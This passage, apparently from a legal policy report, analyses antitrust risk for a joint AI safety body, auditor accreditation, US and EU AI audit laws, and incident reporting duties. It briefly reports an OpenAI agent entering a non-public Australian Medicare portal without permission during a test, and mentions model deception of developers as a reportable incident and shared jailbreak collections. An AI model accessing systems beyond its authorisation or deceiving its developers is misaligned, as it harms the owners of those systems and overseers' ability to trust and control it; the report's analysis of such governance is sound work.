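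A challenger would describe decision A as an agreement to limit production, which is a restriction by object. SAFA would reply that the decision's object is to find dangerous abilities and that only a failed test leads to a delay. The reply is reasonable if the pass mark is published in advance and applies to every member. If SAFA's board could decide case by case, the arrangement would look more like UEFA's approval system, which lacked clear and objective criteria. SAFA would then have to prove benefits to people who buy AI. It could argue that many buyers are also potential victims of a cyberattack, but the benefit to everyone else would count for less.

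Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the European Commission may be reluctant to accept that safety requires rivals to slow down together. Britain's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same prohibition as Article 101. British courts generally still follow *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, but *Superleague* does not bind them because the Court decided it after Brexit. A member's lawyers might therefore defend a delay clause more easily in Britain than in the EU.

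### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei brought the issue into public debate on 12 September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the US government should mediate discussions between AI companies "or at least enable" them. He added that the government would not need to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

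OpenAI disagreed that the companies needed an antitrust exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also saw no need to wait for an exemption. He had reportedly told employees that a standards body would have to be created without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

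Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging details of a new attack on AI models is similar. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily cover release dates or the pace of development, which Amodei wants companies to coordinate. A waiver for conversations might let SAFA's members safely discuss a delay rule, but a contract enforcing the rule would need separate protection.

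Speaking for himself on 15 September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Lawmakers also worried that an exemption could strengthen the largest companies (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

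The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said two days later that the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said nobody had asked for a meeting (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. If so, they either approached regulators after Woodward spoke or went to someone else. They also sought much more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

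Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under a waiver. His objection amounts to the charge that the large developers want a cartel. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes that charge explicitly, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for a waiver as a ruse.

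The cartel objection is stronger against some joint decisions than others. If three developers delay only their own models, a competitor such as Cohere gains time to catch up. Cohere has more reason to worry if the three choose a test that is expensive for small companies and then persuade customers or Congress to require it. But a delay can still hurt customers, who wait longer for better models or pay the same price for less capable ones.

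On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They rely mainly on the public replies in which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to a joint decision (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove that the executives reached an agreement and did not merely share an opinion. Future plaintiffs could use a signed SAFA contract as proof of an agreement.

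*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The judge refused to separate it in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling was procedural and does not show who will win.

The administration had taken no reported step towards a waiver by early December. On 5 November the Justice Department announced an AI task force that includes its Antitrust Division, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The department published guidance on 3 December on how prosecutors will judge companies' AI controls, but Smalley's (2026) account, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, mentions no antitrust protection. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed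 in November opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful.

### Decision A as advice, contract and public order

SAFA could make the 30-day delay a recommendation, enforce it as a contractual duty, or leave the order to a public authority.

| Form of the delay | Is the developer bound? | US antitrust risk | EU antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA recommends it | No | Low, if each developer decides alone | Low, unless the advice is a means of coordinating rivals |
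| Members' contracts require it | Yes, if the clause is lawful | Substantial; probably the rule of reason for a narrow rule | Substantial; possibly a restriction by object |
| A public authority orders it under a statute | Yes | Low for obeying the order | Low if the law leaves the developer no choice |

A recommendation becomes riskier if developers privately assure one another that they will follow it. SAFA can reduce the risk by publishing its test result and letting the developer decide, without consulting its rivals, whether to release the model. The developer could then release it as soon as the result is published.

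If SAFA has a contract, it can ask a judge to stop the release, but the developer can argue that the clause violates antitrust law. Under the rule of reason, the judge would need evidence about the market, the test and less restrictive alternatives. A full trial would take far longer than 30 days, so the judge would have to predict quickly who would win, and might well refuse the injunction if the antitrust question was close.

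If the developer waits and 10 million subscribers later prove that the delay cost each of them $2, their loss is $20 million, which US law triples to $60 million. Each company that joined an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum and, under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), cannot make the others pay a share. If SAFA had qualified for protection under the 2004 Act, it would owe $20 million plus costs, but its members could still owe the full $60 million. A developer that obeyed the order could therefore lose a month's sales and also have to pay damages.

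An order from a public authority avoids most of this, because the developer is obeying the law, not bargaining with its rivals. But the authority must have legal power to give the order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to approve it. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves, but that request would not protect a delay clause either.

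A court can also order a delay. In November four non-profits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The companies could obey such an order without breaking antitrust law. But if they settled by promising a common pause, they would have made an agreement, and under *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) a settlement can itself break antitrust law.

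## How an auditor's finding gets consequences

A joint body that recognises auditors faces less risk under competition law than one that orders delays, because an audit report does not keep a product off the market. For the same reason, the audited company can ignore the auditor's opinion unless a contract, certificate or law attaches a consequence to it.

### Six jobs in an audit

In any audit, somebody has to set the criteria, recognise the auditor, give it access, pay it, receive its report and act on it. For the annual accounts of an American public company, these jobs are divided among several parties. A private board writes the accounting standards, and federal law determines which firms may audit. The company opens its books to the auditor and pays it, and the report goes to shareholders and the SEC. If the auditor gives an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts are materially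 wrong, the SEC will not normally accept them. Without acceptable accounts, the company cannot sell new shares to the public and may lose its stock exchange listing. The auditor does not order these consequences, which follow from securities law and exchange rules.

Under the White House Accord, the developer does most of the jobs itself, since it hires the external auditor and a committee of its board receives the report.

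### Accreditation and certification

Many industries use a longer chain, in which a certifier audits the company and an accreditation body oversees the certifier. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, hires a certifier. The certifier's auditors read the company's policies, interview staff and sample its records, and a colleague who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. The accreditation body checks the certifier's competence and watches some of its audits. ISO and the IEC published a standard for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025.

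When this chain is purely private, the certifier can withdraw the company's certificate and the accreditation body can withdraw its recognition of the certifier, but neither can fine the company or make it change its product. If the certificate is withdrawn, the company loses whatever value it had for customers.

SAFA plans to qualify auditors, which would put it at the top of such a chain. This would be simple in the United States, because several private accreditation bodies already compete there. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which must be not-for-profit and free of commercial pressure. SAFA could still recognise auditors in Europe under its own label, but no European authority would have to treat that recognition as accreditation.

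### Notified bodies

For some products, EU law requires a private certifier's approval before sale. A national authority designates the certifier and notifies the European Commission, so these certifiers are called notified bodies. A manufacturer of breast implants, for example, cannot lawfully sell them in the EU without a notified body's certificate. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

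Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess themselves. A notified body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI built into products that already need one, such as many medical devices. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline. The provider must be able to appeal. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies, so this route would not help with a filter missing from a frontier model.

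A private certifier can also control a market without any such designation. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings that join water and gas pipes. It sold them in Germany with a certificate from the DVGW, a private association for the gas and water industry. The DVGW added a 3,000-hour test to its standard and in 2005 cancelled the certificate because Fra.bo had not submitted a passing result. German law let companies sell uncertified fittings, but it presumed that certified ones were compliant, and almost nobody bought uncertified ones.

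Fra.bo argued that the DVGW had obstructed trade between member states. The rules on free movement of goods normally bind governments, and the DVGW was a private body outside government control. In *Fra.bo v DVGW* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the rules still applied to the DVGW, because national law treated its certificates as proof of compliance, which in practice kept uncertified products off the market. A certifier in that position has to justify its tests much as a state would. If a member state accepted only SAFA-recognised audits as proof of safety, SAFA could face the same duty towards a developer that had never joined it.

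*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) concerned what certifiers owe the people certificates are meant to protect. Elisabeth Schmitt had received implants in 2008 from a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had checked the company's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. The manufacturer was insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes.

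The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. National law would decide whether the body owed patients damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later because nothing had alerted TÜV to a problem. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,500 women. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

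An AI auditor that visits by appointment is even easier to deceive than TÜV was, because a developer could switch on a filter for the day, whereas the manufacturer TÜV inspected had to hide drums of silicone.

### A regulator for auditors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress decided that American auditors should no longer police themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, the private non-profit whose board the SEC appoints. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget and can reverse its penalties. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, so it does not depend on dues from the auditors it regulates.

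A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit an American public company. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, checking a sample of their audits. It can fine a firm or end its right to audit public companies. If it criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for a year and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem, which gives the firm a reason to act even without a fine.

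For years China refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors there. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years running. The PCAOB had no power over Beijing, but hundreds of Chinese companies wanted to keep their American investors, and China granted access in 2022.

The PCAOB had investigated a small Nevada accounting firm, which argued in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the whole body was unconstitutional. The SEC could remove PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that these two layers of protection left the president too little control. It struck down only the PCAOB members' protection and let the PCAOB continue operating.

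The SEC has since used that control to force out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025 and to appoint a new chair and three other new members in early 2026. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan because it broke the rules for budget bills. An AI equivalent could face similar treatment whenever a new president took office.

The PCAOB's power over auditors depends on a separate law that requires companies to be audited. If audits were optional, an auditor facing a strict inspector could sell companies some other kind of review. SAFA could inspect AI auditors as thoroughly as the PCAOB inspects accountants, but it cannot by itself require clients to hire them.

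### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its findings comes from factories in India. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years.

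The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for the new system. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants hired and paid their own auditors as before.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if every plant they reported over the limit really was, at least 52 of every 93 plants that passed (56%) should have failed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters cut most.

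Accurate reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The same reports might have had much less effect if they had gone to a body without those powers.

The trial is relevant to a rule in several AI audit laws that forbids developers to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. This rule would not have fixed the old system in Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because the plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next year. An auditor of AI developers with only four possible clients would be under even more pressure to please them.

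Copying the solution is harder. Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, and if only three firms can examine a frontier model, each will soon be assigned to the same developers again. Measuring soot takes hours and follows a fixed method, whereas testing a model can take weeks and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Surprise rechecks are the easiest part to copy, at least for simple facts. In decision B, a second team could send the model the same requests for attack code and see whether anything blocked them. The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how well rechecks would work alone.

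### The new state laws

Three state laws of 2026 deal with AI audits, and each leaves out part of the chain.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and a procedure for removing the title. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and a California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that it underwent an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

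Earlier versions went further. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm from a certified model (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025)). A later draft, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Immunity would have made a certificate so valuable that developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier. The enacted version avoids that problem, but it gives a developer little reason to pay for an audit that might go badly.

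California's AB 1405 is closer to a licence. From 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit, and they must state what they could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to respond. But an auditor can register just by supplying information about itself, including a description of its methods, and the state disclaims any endorsement. The law also doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit, and the report goes only to the audited company.

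Illinois, by contrast, became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers when SB 315 was signed into law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty starts in 2028 and covers developers that, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework covering the topics the Act lists, and whether it has followed that framework.

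The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be competent but names no agency to decide whether it is. The developer chooses the auditor, and may ban it from taking notes or removing documents. The developer also receives the report first, and may redact trade secrets and security details. It then has 30 days to publish the redacted copy and send it to the state. An adverse finding is not itself an offence, but the attorney general, and no one else, can sue under the Act for the breach behind it, such as failing to follow the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones.

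The three laws would work better together than any of them would alone. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't check the auditor. California plans to check auditors, but hiring one is voluntary there. An Illinois developer could choose a California IVO, and a court might give the IVO's audit more weight.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, in the version published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would combine these measures in two layers of review. Large frontier developers would need an annual audit almost identical to the one in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO.

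This IVO would check whether the developer kept its promises and whether its framework was good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs and could order extra assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

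The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary could write regulations that required corrective action in some circumstances. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A public official would therefore make the coercive decision, which should reduce the risk of a nondelegation challenge.

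The bill would make an IVO immune from suits over catastrophic harm from models it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so victims would have almost no claim against a careless one. The immunity might persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. It would also leave the licence as the main check on their work, and an IVO can protect its licence by recommending unnecessary corrections.

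LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that federal audit proposals have not become law yet. Trahan's rewrite may also change the verification clause.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo an audit | Who approves the auditor | Who receives the report | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
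| California SB 813 | Nobody | State agency designates IVOs | No rule on individual findings | No penalty |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody under this law | State agency registers auditors without endorsing them | The audited company | No penalty under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | The developer; the public and the state see a redacted copy | Attorney general can sue over the underlying breach |
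| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | As in Illinois, with copies to federal officials | Attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Very large frontier developers | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer and the Under Secretary together | Referral to the Secretary if the risk is imminent |

### Decision B under a contract, a certificate and a statute

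In decision B, an auditor reports that a developer isn't running its promised filter against requests for attack code.

Suppose first that the promise is in a contract with a bank that uses the model. If the contract doesn't mention audits, the report is only evidence. The bank has to prove that the filter was missing, and the developer can call its own expert. The contract could instead make the auditor's finding final and let the bank stop paying if the filter isn't back within ten days. English courts enforce such clauses. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), the Court of Appeal refused to reopen an accountant's valuation that the parties had agreed to accept. Even if the valuation was wrong, the accountant had done what they asked. The auditor's finding would then bind the developer and the bank, but other customers would need their own clauses.

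If the developer holds a certificate, the consequence depends on what the certifier examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems, so the certifier would ask why nobody noticed the missing filter. The developer might keep its certificate by correcting the procedure that should have caught the problem. A certificate for the model itself that required the filter would be more useful here, because the certifier could suspend it the same day. Any customer whose contract required a valid certificate could then terminate the contract. The developer would lose very little if its customers' contracts had no such requirement.

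In Illinois, from 2028, running the model without the filter may breach the Act if the developer's published framework includes the filter. The attorney general can then use the audit report as a guide to the evidence. But the audit happens once a year, so the filter could be missing for months before anyone checks. The developer could also redact the finding from the public version of the report, perhaps with good reason, because attackers would otherwise learn that nothing was blocking them.

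If the filter had been missing for 60 days, the Illinois penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, assuming a court treated the whole period as one violation. The FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so the maximum would be $60 million, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to restore the filter. Neither penalty applies if the filter is not in the framework, even if the developer clearly promised it to the bank.

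The report may still limit what the developer can later say. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had never checked its filter might rely on that excuse, but it could hardly do so if it kept telling the public that the filter works after reading the auditor's report.

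## Duties to report and share incidents

A fault can go unnoticed for months between annual audits. A rule requiring developers to report incidents can reveal it sooner, but the developer often has the most to lose from reporting. Unlike a standards body, a body that collects incident reports therefore has to define which events count, set a reporting deadline, and have a way to detect when a developer fails to report. Developers will tell it more if it keeps their reports confidential and nobody can use a report to sue or punish the company that sent it.

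### What a contract can supply

Members can agree among themselves on what counts as an incident and how soon it must be reported. For example, SAFA's planned incident rules could cover every case in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) enters someone's computer system without permission. Members could also agree to let inspectors search their logs for unreported incidents.

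They have less control over confidentiality. A contract can forbid SAFA's staff from showing a report to a journalist or a rival, but a court can order SAFA to produce the report if a victim sues the developer. A regulator with investigative powers can demand it too. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a federal agency investigating a discrimination complaint wanted the confidential reviews behind a university's refusal to give a professor tenure. The university argued that reviewers would be less frank if outsiders could read their comments. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the demand and declined to create a protection that Congress had not provided.

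In 2005, Congress passed a law that generally prevents patients who sue for malpractice from obtaining reports that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation. Patients can still get the ordinary medical records and use them to prove what happened. An AI statute could likewise protect the incident report but not the developer's logs. SAFA's members could not create this protection by contract, because the victim and the court would not be parties to it.

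### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share safety information, which all members had signed by March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and restricted to member firms. The agreement covers weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or hacking.

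The parties are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or planning its response to an incident. This limit should make it harder to exploit a rival's disclosure commercially, and it reduces the competition law risk of rivals exchanging information.

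The agreement is not public. The Forum's descriptions of it don't mention any event that a member must report, any deadline or any penalty, so it seems to restrict the company that receives information more than the company that has it. A member whose model had been stolen could apparently keep the theft secret without breaching the agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. These exchanges are probably useful, but the only evidence is the Forum's own account.

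The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to liability or triggers a duty to report. It also prefers voluntary channels for near misses, because a broad legal definition could bury serious incidents under trivial ones. That danger is real, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The nuclear and aviation industries both learned from fatal or near-fatal accidents that word of a near miss may not reach other operators without a deliberate effort to share it.

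### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening but closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not heard about the Ohio incident, made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

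The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO is a private non-profit, and every company that runs an American commercial reactor belongs to it. It analyses incidents and sends the lessons to all its members. It also sends a team to each plant about every two years to watch the staff at work, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but INPO presents them to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to face the others.

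INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against damage, so a company that left INPO would have to find other cover. Federal law also makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident, with each owing more than $100 million per reactor if the damage is high enough. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

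The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor. In March 1987 it shut down Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. Its opinion clearly mattered after the shutdown, when it sent the company a scathing assessment of its management and the company's president and chairman soon left.

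It is also harder for a company to hide an incident from INPO because it would have to hide it from the regulator, the NRC, as well. Operators must notify the NRC of serious events within hours, and NRC inspectors work full-time at the plants.

Even INPO has needed a statutory exemption to keep its incident reports confidential. It gave the NRC copies on condition that the NRC kept them private, but an anti-nuclear group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to refuse, because the Act exempts confidential commercial information and INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily.

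SAFA could copy INPO's visits and private ratings without any new law, but no comparable insurer or regulator would back it. Its members would also have more reason to hide mistakes from one another, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so a company lost few customers by admitting a mistake to another operator.

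### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake there six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may telephone with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details, return the slip with the reporter's name on it and add the anonymous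 account to a public database.

Two government measures protect the reporter. An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use the report in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. Under a separate policy, when the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The event must also not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

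The FAA could withdraw the policy without asking Congress, and neither measure prevents a passenger from suing. But once NASA has returned the slip, it holds little that would identify the pilot to a court.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation, because a description of an incident might point to one of five companies. A pilot who reports an incident mainly fears the FAA, but an engineer who reports one that her company has concealed needs protection against dismissal more than against a fine.

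### Existing duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 gives such protection to employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). Since January 2026, it has also required frontier developers to report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

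The law's narrow definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. An event that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law would usually not cover a near miss like those at Davis-Besse or Dulles.

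Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers. Coverage can also be unclear, because it depends on how much computation a developer uses for training, which companies seldom disclose. In late January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

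The public cannot obtain the incident reports under California's public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. SB 53 doesn't bar the attorney general from using a report against the developer that filed it. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

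New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Tam notes. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but large developers have only 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of fundamental rights. The code of practice turns this into deadlines for its signatories:

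- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

The first report can be brief, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This largely answers the Forum's concern that short deadlines will force companies to guess at causes. The deadlines are commitments under the code, but a provider that breaches the Act's own reporting duty risks fines under the Act. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have a separate duty to report incidents to national authorities.

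Britain has no mandatory AI incident reporting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in British AI law and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia

Australia had no such duty either when an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. During an internal test, the agent was looking for information on medical spending and saw non-public statistics and file names. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

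The government therefore found out 84 days after the breach, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for disclosures and later said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

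On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. The review's findings are unpublished, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several recommendations. One is to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, including for "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that an AI system's developers did not intend. Another is to explore making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

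The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly to a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not defined "incident" or set the reporting deadline or penalties.

Australia's limited-use protections already restrict how the government can use some information that companies give it about cyber incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee's final report addresses the fear of self-incrimination by proposing to extend these protections, so that regulators could not base penalties on what a company was required to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Like the FAA's regulation, the change would protect only the report, so regulators could still investigate independently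 and penalise the company on other evidence.

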